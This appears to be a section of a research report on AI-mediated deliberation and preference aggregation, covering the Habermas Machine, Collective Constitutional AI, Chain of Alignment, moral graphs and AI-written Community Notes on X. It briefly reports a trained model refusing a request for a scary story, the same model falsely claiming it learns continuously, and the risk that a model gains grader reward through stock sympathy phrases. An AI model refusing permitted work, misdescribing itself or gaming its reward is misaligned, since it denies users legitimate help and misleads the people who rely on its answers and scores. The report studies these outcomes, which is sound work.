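Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the rounds in the three main sets of groups. Tessler and colleagues used these rounds to test whether the statements reflected the minority's opinions. They converted every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its position on a line from "agree" to "disagree" on the question. They then estimated which mixture of the majority's and the minority's opinions best matched the position of each group statement.

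The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because a first statement close to the majority's view draws critiques from the minority, which then shape the revision. The measure is imprecise, because a text's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in the ratings people gave their own positions. It also covers only which side a statement leans toward, so a minority's particular reasons could disappear from the text without changing the result.

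*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that this finding holds only on average, while the voting rule gives a minority no guarantee in any particular group. Suppose three members rank three statements A, C, B and the other two rank them B, C, A. Statement A wins under the Schulze method because it beats each rival by three votes to two, even though two of the five members rank it last and nobody ranks C last.

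Chooi and colleagues propose a stricter standard, the proportional veto core. A coalition T out of n voters can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it:

share of statements that everyone in T prefers > 1 − |T|/n + ε

With ε = 0, a coalition of 30% can block any statement that its members all rank below the same 70% of the alternatives. In the example, the two minority members are 40% of the group, so they need to agree on more than 60% of the statements as better than A to block it. They both prefer the same two-thirds, so they can. The three majority members can likewise block B, which leaves only C. Unlike the scores used by Polis and Remesh, this rule protects every possible coalition, and nobody has to define the groups first.

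A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it, and it measures how far the statement is from meeting the standard. Chooi and colleagues calculated it in simulations with 100 artificial voters and 100 statements per topic, all produced by a language model. Each voting rule had access to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. On abortion, the statements chosen by the Schulze method had an average critical ε of 0.011, compared with 0.001 for a rule designed to satisfy the veto core and 0.061 for a random statement. A value of 0.011 means that ignoring about 1% of the voters would remove the objection, so the Schulze method's fault, though real, was small in these simulations.

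The model that writes the statements can matter more. Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write a common-ground statement on abortion from the 20 sampled statements. With a mixed population, the average critical ε was 0.006. When all the voters were conservatives, it rose to 0.231, which was worse than picking a statement at random. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered it to 0.107. The researchers suggest this happens because developers align such models to the general population, so the models predict poorly what an unusual group would accept. Selecting among drafts cannot fix this if every draft has the same slant.

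Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five people, but suggested that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarize that many. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view was a minority one. Every model represented minority opinions less well than the others. The models wrote plain summaries, without predicted votes or a critique round, so the result does not refute the Habermas Machine, but it suggests that the system's balance between majority and minority views in groups of five may not carry over to a thousand people.

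### What people endorse when they endorse a statement

Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. Someone may endorse such a statement as a fair account of the discussion while still rejecting the majority's position. High endorsement can therefore mean that people agree on a policy, or only that they agree on how their views differ.

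Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never claimed that discussion should be steered toward consensus, but treated a degree of consensus as a precondition for proper discussion. The paper also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method all contain choices about what deliberation is for. For example, the Schulze method's preference for majorities is a political choice that participants never discuss.

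In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the developers of the Habermas Machine accept that "common ground" can mean several things. It can be a text that records where the group agrees and disagrees, as an agenda for further discussion. It can also be an outcome that people accept because the process was fair, even though some disagree with it.

A reward based on whether raters personally agree with a statement gives the model a reason to leave out every contested point, which is why people worry about bland answers. If raters are instead asked whether the statement describes their view fairly, an accurate account of a disagreement can score well with both sides. Tessler and colleagues asked participants about both personal agreement and quality, and trained the reward model on rankings that reflected agreement.

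### Successors that change the method

Later researchers have mostly altered parts of the system. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* applies fairness while writing the statement instead of when choosing among drafts. The method represents each participant with a language model given that person's opinion. It writes the statement a few words at a time, searching for the continuation that is most probable under the least satisfied participant's model. Looking several words ahead is important because a search that considers only the next word tends to choose noncommittal words when every specific one would displease somebody. A longer search can keep a controversial opening if a later qualification makes it acceptable.

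On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the researchers measured how improbable each statement was under the model of the least satisfied participant, with lower scores being better. Their best search method scored 2.9, choosing the best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.4, and the original Habermas Machine scored 15.7. The comparison is strongly biased towards the new method, because that method optimised the same measure used in the test and the same model wrote and judged its statements, whereas a different model wrote the Habermas Machine's. No participants rated the new statements.

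Other projects use language models to do some or all of the participants' work. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) keeps a fine-tuned Chinchilla as the mediator and trains language models to take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) also uses AI representatives, on the grounds that human attention is now the bottleneck, since a mediator can process hundreds of opinions but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. An earlier system by Ding and Ito, described in *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), has no human participants and uses GPT-3 to generate and evaluate the opinions.

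These designs make scoring practical for large-scale training, but they remove the check that made the DeepMind results credible. In both DeepMind studies, real participants judged the statements selected using the predictions. If a model writes the opinions, critiques and verdicts, its errors about what people will accept can persist through every stage.

### Agreement between individuals and agreement across camps

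Polis, Community Notes and Remesh look for agreement across a known or inferred division. Neither DeepMind system does this, so neither uses a bridging score in the strict sense. Bakker, Tessler and their colleagues treated participants as individuals with equal weight and did not know how they had voted on other issues.

The difference becomes clearer as groups grow. Suppose again that one camp scores a statement at 0.9 and the other scores it at 0.2, while everyone scores an alternative at 0.7. With four people in the first camp and one in the second, the alternative had the higher geometric mean over individuals. With 19 people in the first camp and one in the second, the one-sided statement wins, 0.83 to 0.70. If we treat the scores as approval rates and multiply one rate per camp, as Polis does, the one-sided statement gets 0.18 and the alternative gets 0.49, whatever the sizes of the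 camps. Taking the minimum over individuals would also protect the lone dissenter, but in a large group it would let any one person with unusual views determine the score.

Equal weighting also lets the systems count agreement where there was little disagreement to bridge. In 23% of the main rounds, the members did not disagree at the start. Even when five people disagree about one question, they may share most of their other views, in which case their endorsement is weak evidence that a statement would be acceptable to opposing camps in the wider population.

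A developer could keep the personalised reward model but combine its predictions differently. Instead of five participants' opinions, the system would use written opinions from a larger group whose past votes place them in different camps. It would predict each person's agreement with a draft, average the predictions within each camp, and use the product or the minimum of those averages as the reward. The DeepMind studies give some reason to expect the individual predictions to be informative, since participants judged the statements to be better when the predictions were used to choose among drafts. But the predictions were only used to rank 16 drafts at a time, which is easier than guiding reinforcement learning.

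## Using cross-group agreement to choose the rules a model is trained on

Cross-group agreement can also shape a model indirectly. People vote on general rules for its behaviour, the developer uses a bridging score to pick the rules that have support in every group, and a grader model then scores answers against them. The developer doesn't have to predict how opposing groups would rate each new answer, because the groups vote only on the rules. But people who endorse the same rule may still disagree about the answers it leads to.

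### How Collective Constitutional AI turned votes into rules

The fullest trial of this approach used Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains a model using a written list of principles (a constitution). The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a grader model chooses the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from human judgments of which answers are more helpful.

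Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its Claude models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write another one on Polis. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it included only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted off-topic statements.

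The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' approval rates. They wanted a constitution about as long as Anthropic's, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% approval in both groups, or with 95% in one and about 76% in the other. No statement could pass with less than 72% in either group, so the cut-off was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process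 as "a kind of rule by the majority". People who voted against a principle still had no way to opt out of it.

It is unclear how much the bridging score affected the result. Participants agreed on most statements, and the median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off. The score did exclude two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. But Huang and colleagues did not compare their list with one chosen by total approval, and the two lists might have been almost the same. Participants also cast at most 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements. The Polis score is unreliable when so many votes are missing, so some statements near the cut-off may have been wrongly included or excluded.

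Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A principle that had barely passed the cut-off counted as much in training as one with nearly unanimous support. Huang and colleagues mention that one could instead keep every statement and use those with higher scores more often, but they didn't try it.

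### How the trained model differed

The researchers trained two models the same size as Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. One used the Public constitution and the other Anthropic's, which they called the Standard constitution. The data, settings and random seed were otherwise the same.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
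| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. A model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, and they label the measure "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in their text, so the difference is weak evidence about which model was safer.

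The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given context doesn't settle a question. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, especially on disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the overall difference as clear but small. The comparison shows that changing the principles changed the model, but not that cross-group agreement was the reason, because a list the same people had chosen by simple majority might have had the same effect.

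The political results are less encouraging for bridging. The OpinionQA test compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, so the new constitution did not remove the existing tilt. The Public model also matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the Standard model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model more often declining to give opinions.

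Several of the published answers show how a widely supported principle can lead to answers its supporters may not have wanted. The Public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the Public model refused a user's request for a very scary story. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said that it learned continuously, while the Standard model correctly said that it could not. However, the Public model explained why the moon landings were real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to separate the two models, so these answers don't show how often such differences occur.

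The researchers also did not measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow a given principle. Anthropic thinks using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

Choices outside the constitution also affected how the models behaved. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous responses, because the training data gave too much weight to harmlessness. The researchers fixed this by reducing that weight, a decision the public had not voted on.

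### Separating aims from rules

In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), the public votes on what a model should achieve, and experts write the rules for achieving it. A grader model then scores each answer against those rules to produce a rule-based reward.

This division exists because a person who rates an answer is also predicting its effects. Suppose two raters both want a user in crisis to be safe. One prefers an answer that immediately gives a helpline number, while the other thinks this would make the user end the conversation. Their ratings conflict even though they share an aim, and one of them must be wrong about what would help. If they vote on the aim instead, their agreement becomes visible, and someone with relevant training can judge the means.

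Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of mental health request: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. They recruited about 600 US adults for two rounds on Remesh, about 300 in each. In the first round, participants proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that a chatbot should respect. GPT-4 turned statements with high max-min scores into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts refined them.

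In the second round, participants voted on the objectives, one of which was that the user avoids impulsive actions. Each objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The final sets had 96% to 98% support overall and 92% to 96% in the least supportive group.

The experts then helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request, such as not telling a user that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms. For each rule and objective, the researchers took the share of experts who expected the rule to help and subtracted the share who expected it to hurt. The average over all the objectives is the rule's weight w(r). The reward for answer y to prompt x is

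RBR(x, y) = Σ s(x, y, r) · w(r) / Σ w(r)

where s(x, y, r) is the grader's score for how well the answer follows rule r, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). If an answer fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and scores −0.5 on a rule with weight 0.3, its reward is (0.6 − 0.15) / 0.9 = 0.5.

The public's votes decide which objectives the experts work from but don't enter this formula, so an objective with 80% support counts as much as one with 98%. Because the formula is a sum, following some rules can also offset breaking another. With nine equally weighted rules, an answer that breaks one and follows eight still scores 0.78, even if the broken rule was the one that would have kept the user safe. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores interactions between rules.

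To test the reward, mental health experts judged how well 65 chatbot responses served the objectives. Their average judgements correlated with the reward at 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.90. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only to 0.833, so weighting the rules differently added little.

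This is a good result for a reward that a model can compute automatically, but Konya and colleagues did not train a model with it. The 65 responses came from models that had not been trained to score well on these rules. During training, a model could learn to get high scores from the grader by using stock phrases of sympathy, which would lower the correlation. The public did not rate the responses, so the test shows that the reward matches experts' judgement of the objectives but does not show whether people from different groups would approve of the answers.

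### Do people agree more readily on aims?

Konya and colleagues note that an earlier chatbot policy on mental health, produced by a similar process, had only 76% support. They suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the improvement. The comparison can't establish this, because the two texts also differed in other ways and the same people did not vote on both. The participants were also unusually favourable to AI. Among them, 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% of the US public.

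The researchers asked experts whether they personally supported each rule and, separately, whether it would help to achieve the objectives. Personal support correlated slightly negatively (−0.17 on average) with how useful the rule was for predicting the experts' judgements of responses, while expected helpfulness correlated positively (0.23). Both correlations are small and come from the same 65 responses, but they suggest that even for specialists, liking a rule is different from predicting its effects.

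The argument works best when people share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. Mental health is a favourable case because almost everyone wants a distressed user to be safe. When people disagree about the aim, asking about aims doesn't help. The two statements about liberty and the common good in the Polis vote expressed aims, and both failed.

Agreement also seems to weaken as principles become more specific. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and to rate criteria for a good answer to each prompt. The criteria often conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, while another was to include relevant Islamic context.

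The researchers then cut each prompt's list from about 15 criteria on average to at most four that were compatible and highly rated. In a follow-up study, scores based on these short lists ordered 76% of pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, about as well as the full lists did. The short-list scores matched individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time. A few shared criteria can therefore predict the average preference fairly well, but they don't explain much of the disagreement between people. Hitzig and colleagues selected criteria by average rating and warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. A developer could instead select criteria by a bridging score.

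In a direct test, the same people, drawn from groups that usually disagree, would vote on the aims, the rules and the answers for one set of prompts. If they largely agreed on the aims but not on the answers, researchers could then ask whether they disagreed about the answers' likely effects or had understood the aims differently from the start.

### The moral graph: choosing the wiser value

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, rejects bridging as a way to choose values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that bridging selects "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". People's values improve with experience, so what most people already share may be less wise than what a few have learned. They also criticise the public constitution as vague, citing its instruction to choose the response with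 "the most good qualities". But another of their examples, a statement that AI should not give advice, was not in that constitution because it had too little support.

The institute's alternative is the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a particular situation. The researchers tried it with 500 Americans and three prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to when responding, and summarised the answer as a "values card". GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the first value was linked to the second in the graph. The trial produced 85 values and 100 links.

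PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, then follows these links to find the leading values. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, some of B's support passes to C. A value that few people suggested can therefore come first. The researchers found one example, "Informed Autonomy", which participants who had considered or had an abortion suggested most often. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

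The test for a link is very different from bridging because it needs only a majority of those who judge the story, and that majority could come entirely from one political camp. The result also depends on GPT-4, which writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Still, 89% of participants thought their value was placed fairly in the graph. Participants also rated the process more favourably than those in two Polis consultations rated theirs, although the institute ran all three.

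Nobody has shown that a model trained on such a graph behaves better. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier post by the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes how the training could work. A reward model would find the part of the graph closest to a prompt, select the leading values there and score how well an answer applied them. The institute released a trained model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024, but according to its page, it was trained on synthetic conversations about values, not on values the public had voted on.

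### Public rules since 2025

*Apertus* (2025), a language model from the Swiss AI Initiative, is the closest recent example of training on publicly endorsed rules. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter based on Swiss and international constitutional norms, then surveyed Swiss residents, who largely agreed with all of its principles. A grader model applied the charter to answers on controversial topics during training. The public approved these rules but did not propose them, and the team did not use a bridging score to choose among them.

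OpenAI has worked in the opposite direction, using rankings of answers to revise rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked answers to sensitive prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model inferred possible rule changes from the disagreements, and OpenAI adopted some of them. It did not ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

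*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Anthropic's current constitution for Claude into a reward with adjustable weights, but the company, not the public, wrote those principles. Sana and colleagues used the 75 public principles from 2023 to judge models rather than train them. Collective Constitutional AI is therefore still the only one of these projects that both chose rules with a bridging score and trained a model on them.

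*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on record instead of being discarded by a cut-off. The two statements about liberty and the common good could then remain as contested provisions, and the model could learn to present both positions. The 2023 constitution omitted both, which left the model with no guidance on the conflict.

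### Voting on rules or on answers

Voting on rules takes less effort than voting on answers, because one vote on a principle can affect millions of responses. People can also read the rules and object to them, which is much harder with a reward model trained on ratings. And since a grader model applies the rules, the developer doesn't need to know the viewpoints of the people who might read an answer.

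The drawback is that the grader's interpretation of the rules replaces the public's. Suppose 90% of each of two groups support the principle that answers should be balanced, which gives a product of 0.81. The grader then rewards an answer on gun control that 80% of the first group but only 30% of the second consider balanced. That answer's product is 0.24, and training would not reveal the difference. More precise rules leave less to the grader's interpretation, but they are also harder to agree on.

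A developer could check whether groups that agree on the rules also agree on the model's answers by choosing rules with a bridging score, training the model, and asking people from each group to rate a sample of its answers. Huang and colleagues had people compare the Public and Standard models but did not report whether the two opinion groups preferred the same answers.

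## AI-written Community Notes on X and how they are trained

Community Notes also has the largest known deployment of a language model trained on data from a bridging system. The model, CN Grok, is a version of X's Grok that engineers fine-tuned on Community Notes data. It is one of two writing models in the Community Writer, a program that wrote about half of the Helpful notes on X in June 2026. X's engineers have published a detailed account of the program, but the account doesn't describe the reward they used to train CN Grok or compare CN Grok with the program's other writing model, the ordinary Grok. The program also discards most of its drafts and deletes notes that start badly, so its success is weak evidence that the training helped.

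### How AI writers join the programme

X announced an interface for AI writers on 1 July 2025. According to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), the company expected ratings of AI notes to help people develop more accurate and less biased AI, in "a powerful feedback loop". The first AI writer joined on 2 September. Developers must enrol an account as an AI Note Writer before their programs can use the AI Note Writer API to request posts that may need a note, check a draft, and submit or delete a note.

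Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, describe the admission test for new writers. A new writer's notes stay hidden from raters until its 50 most recent ones pass three automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X fine-tuned on past rating tags and note outcomes to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that reached Helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

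Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 published notes and 19 were still active. Only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Thirteen never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published a note.

After admission, a quota limits how many notes a writer can submit each day. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 5% can publish 15 notes a day. The limit rises to 50 at 10%, 200 at 15%, and the maximum of 500 at 20%. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% reach Helpful status and 9.0% reach Not Helpful status. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could publish about five notes a day. If eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are Not Helpful, the limit falls to two notes a day.

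The quota already rewards developers for bridging, although it doesn't change the model's weights. A developer whose notes win agreement from people with opposing views can publish more notes. Developers can raise the share of their notes that succeed by improving the writing or by skipping posts on which agreement is unlikely.

X also sorts the posts it offers to AI writers into four feeds. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with formal requests for a note from several users. The largest has about 24,400 a day, many with weaker signs of demand, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. To use the largest feed, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes over the past 90 days.

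AI writers can only propose notes. Human contributors rate them on a form that labels the text as AI-written, and the usual scoring algorithm decides which notes appear.

### From a post to a published note

For most of the first year, outsiders didn't know who ran the most productive AI writers. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X ran most of these accounts, but the article described the people gaining this influence as hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that the Community Writer's six accounts produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all notes with Helpful status.

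The Community Writer first chooses posts. A small neural network called the Notable Post Model uses a post's text, age and engagement, along with its author's record, to estimate whether the post will receive a Helpful note from anyone. It also screens out posts that will get too few views for a note to collect enough ratings.

Two language models then research the post, with access to the web and to everything public on X. Grok 4.20 works from a long prompt about what makes a note convincing, concise and well sourced, while CN Grok works from a short one. Either model can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or if it can't find good enough sources. Otherwise each writes up to three candidate notes, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model.

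Several filters check the chosen drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector is another Grok model, which X fine-tuned on Community Notes data to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status on a given post. The program samples this prediction five times and applies a stricter threshold where users have shown less demand for a note. The Recent Context Rejector, which has no special training, is given the program's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures in its prompt and rejects drafts that repeat a specific earlier mistake. For posts with pictures or video, the Screenshot Rejector compares the media with the pages the note cites.

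The table shows posts moving through these steps from 2 to 29 June 2026. The rows overlap because posts move to smaller feeds as demand for a note grows. Posts on which the program has already published a note drop out before drafting.

| Feed | Posts in the feed | Kept by the Notable Post Model | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
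| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

The program also reconsiders some posts after 45 minutes, when users may have suggested sources. If its first note has not yet succeeded, it can write a revised note one hour and three hours after the first one. Including these later attempts, it drafted notes about 240,000 times in the four weeks. Its filters stopped about five in six of these drafts before any contributor saw them. It submitted the other 40,000 or so, and about 3,600 of those reached Helpful status.

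Selection continues after publication. Every 60 seconds, a Deletion Model processes each note's ratings so far, counted separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, so it can account for support that comes from only one side. If it predicts failure with high confidence, the program deletes the note, after as few as three ratings. Deleted notes still count against the quota, so X can't improve its hit rate by removing failures.

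### What X has disclosed about CN Grok

Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok as a custom Grok model. They say its post-training (fine-tuning) was "based on Community Notes data" and was meant to make the model better at researching posts, judging them and presenting the result. They add that the process uses information about what people previously found helpful, so that the model will write notes they find helpful. The program's published code includes the prompts for both writers and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, but Miller and colleagues don't mention any training code for CN Grok.

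Nor do they name the training algorithm, the amount of data or the reward. The note intercept does not come up in their description of CN Grok, so we can't tell whether it was the reward, or whether there was a reward at all. At least three methods fit what they wrote:

- CN Grok could have learned to imitate notes that reached Helpful status, as the DeepMind models learned to imitate highly rated statements.
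- It could have learned from pairs of better and worse notes on the same post.
- It could have gone through reinforcement learning, with a predictor such as the Helpfulness Rejector supplying the reward.

In the first method, bridging would affect only the choice of examples. In the other two, the training signal would depend on how X scored the notes, which is unclear from the phrase "based on Community Notes data." CN Grok would have learned from a bridging signal if X used the note intercept or the final status, but from plain popularity if X used each note's average rating.

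Three of the engineers, Miller, Baxter and Coleman, also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that proposed RLCF. In their account of the Community Writer, they cite that paper for the principle that human ratings decide which notes appear, but they do not say that CN Grok implements RLCF.

CN Grok's training data may also be changing as the program grows. If X retrains the model on recent notes, much of the new data will be notes that Grok models wrote and the filters approved. The archive would contain fewer examples of how people respond to notes written in other ways. The Notable Post Model already has a similar problem, because it learns from every post with a Helpful note, including notes written by the Community Writer.

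### Who may train on the data

X publishes its notes and ratings, so Community Notes is unusually open to outside analysis. But X prohibits developers from using its APIs or content to fine-tune or train "a foundation or frontier model", as Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote. Outside developers can still put past notes in a prompt, and the Supernotes researchers trained their small rating predictor on past ratings. But the restriction would affect anyone building a rival to CN Grok, since that would require fine-tuning a large language model on X's data.

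It's less clear what the rule means for small projects. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a bot that covers US politics and mentions some light fine-tuning of an open-source model, but doesn't say what data he used. A university group wanting to publish a full comparison of reward formulas on X's ratings would probably need the company's permission. The July 2025 announcement presented rating feedback as a resource for developing better AI agents, but under this rule X itself is best placed to use it that way.

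### What the June figures measure

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes, and its notes received 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes received about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as other writers' notes did. Early deletion of failing notes probably explains much of this difference, because deleted notes stop collecting ratings.

The Community Writer writes many notes, but its success rate is less remarkable. DiResta calculates that about 9% of its notes reach Helpful status when deleted notes count as failures, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues compared only notes that had a verdict, had enough ratings or had been deleted. On that measure, the Community Writer did better than the other AI writers as a group, though the difference was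 only just significant (p = 0.037). The other writers take most of their posts from the two smaller feeds, where demand for notes is highest, so even an equal success rate could mean that the Community Writer is doing well at a harder task.

X also has practical advantages. Miller and colleagues stress that the program uses only the public API and has the same quotas as everyone else, but the costs differ. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running her own AI writer. Many government websites block automated visitors, and officials often respond to rumours on X, where her bot can read posts only if she pays for access. X's engineers don't have to pay for this access, and few volunteers could afford to draft 240,000 notes to get 3,600 published.

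It's also hard to say how many of these notes people would have written anyway. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no human note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. The figure would be the same if people had stopped writing notes because a bot usually submitted one first. The Community Writer submits the first lasting note on 60% of the posts where both it and other writers submit notes.

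There is some evidence against that explanation, at least for the early months. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. AI writers produced much more after that, so human output may have changed since.

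### A field test of a prompted writer

A study by Li and Bakker is better evidence of what AI can do without being trained to write notes. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They prompted Grok-4-fast to search for evidence from sources across the political spectrum, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and then drafted it. The AI writer skipped 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and another 7% for lack of evidence.

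Li and Bakker did not fine-tune either model on ratings, but they filtered the drafts with ClaimOpinion, which X had trained on past ratings and outcomes. Their result therefore comes from both prompting and a trained filter.

The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

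| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (factor below −0.15) | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 points |
| Right (factor above 0.15) | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 points |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but these averages hide a change in opinion toward the ends of the line. Li and Bakker also fitted a model to the individual ratings, allowing for the fact that some raters are more generous and some notes better than others. For a rater with factor f, the estimated advantage of an AI note, on the scale from 0 to 1, is

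0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage is about 0.10 for raters in the centre and at −0.5 on the left, but only 0.01 for those at 0.5 on the right. It reaches zero at about −1 on the left, and the model predicts that human notes do better beyond about 0.55 on the right. The estimates for the far ends are less certain because Li and Bakker assumed a curve of this simple shape.

This pattern limits how much the AI notes gain from a bridging score. Suppose half of a note's raters are at −0.5 and half at 0.5. The AI note would gain about 0.10 on one side and 0.01 on the other, and its intercept would rise by roughly the midpoint, 0.06, so the gain of 0.10 among people in the centre would overstate its advantage.

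An AI writer can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes collected more ratings as a result, which tends to raise a note's score, so the lower success rate of the AI notes (13%, compared with 18% for human notes) doesn't mean that raters liked them less.

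Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes that appeared within an hour of each other on the same post, and found that 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes reached Helpful status. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes did. When they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average intercept, 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes.

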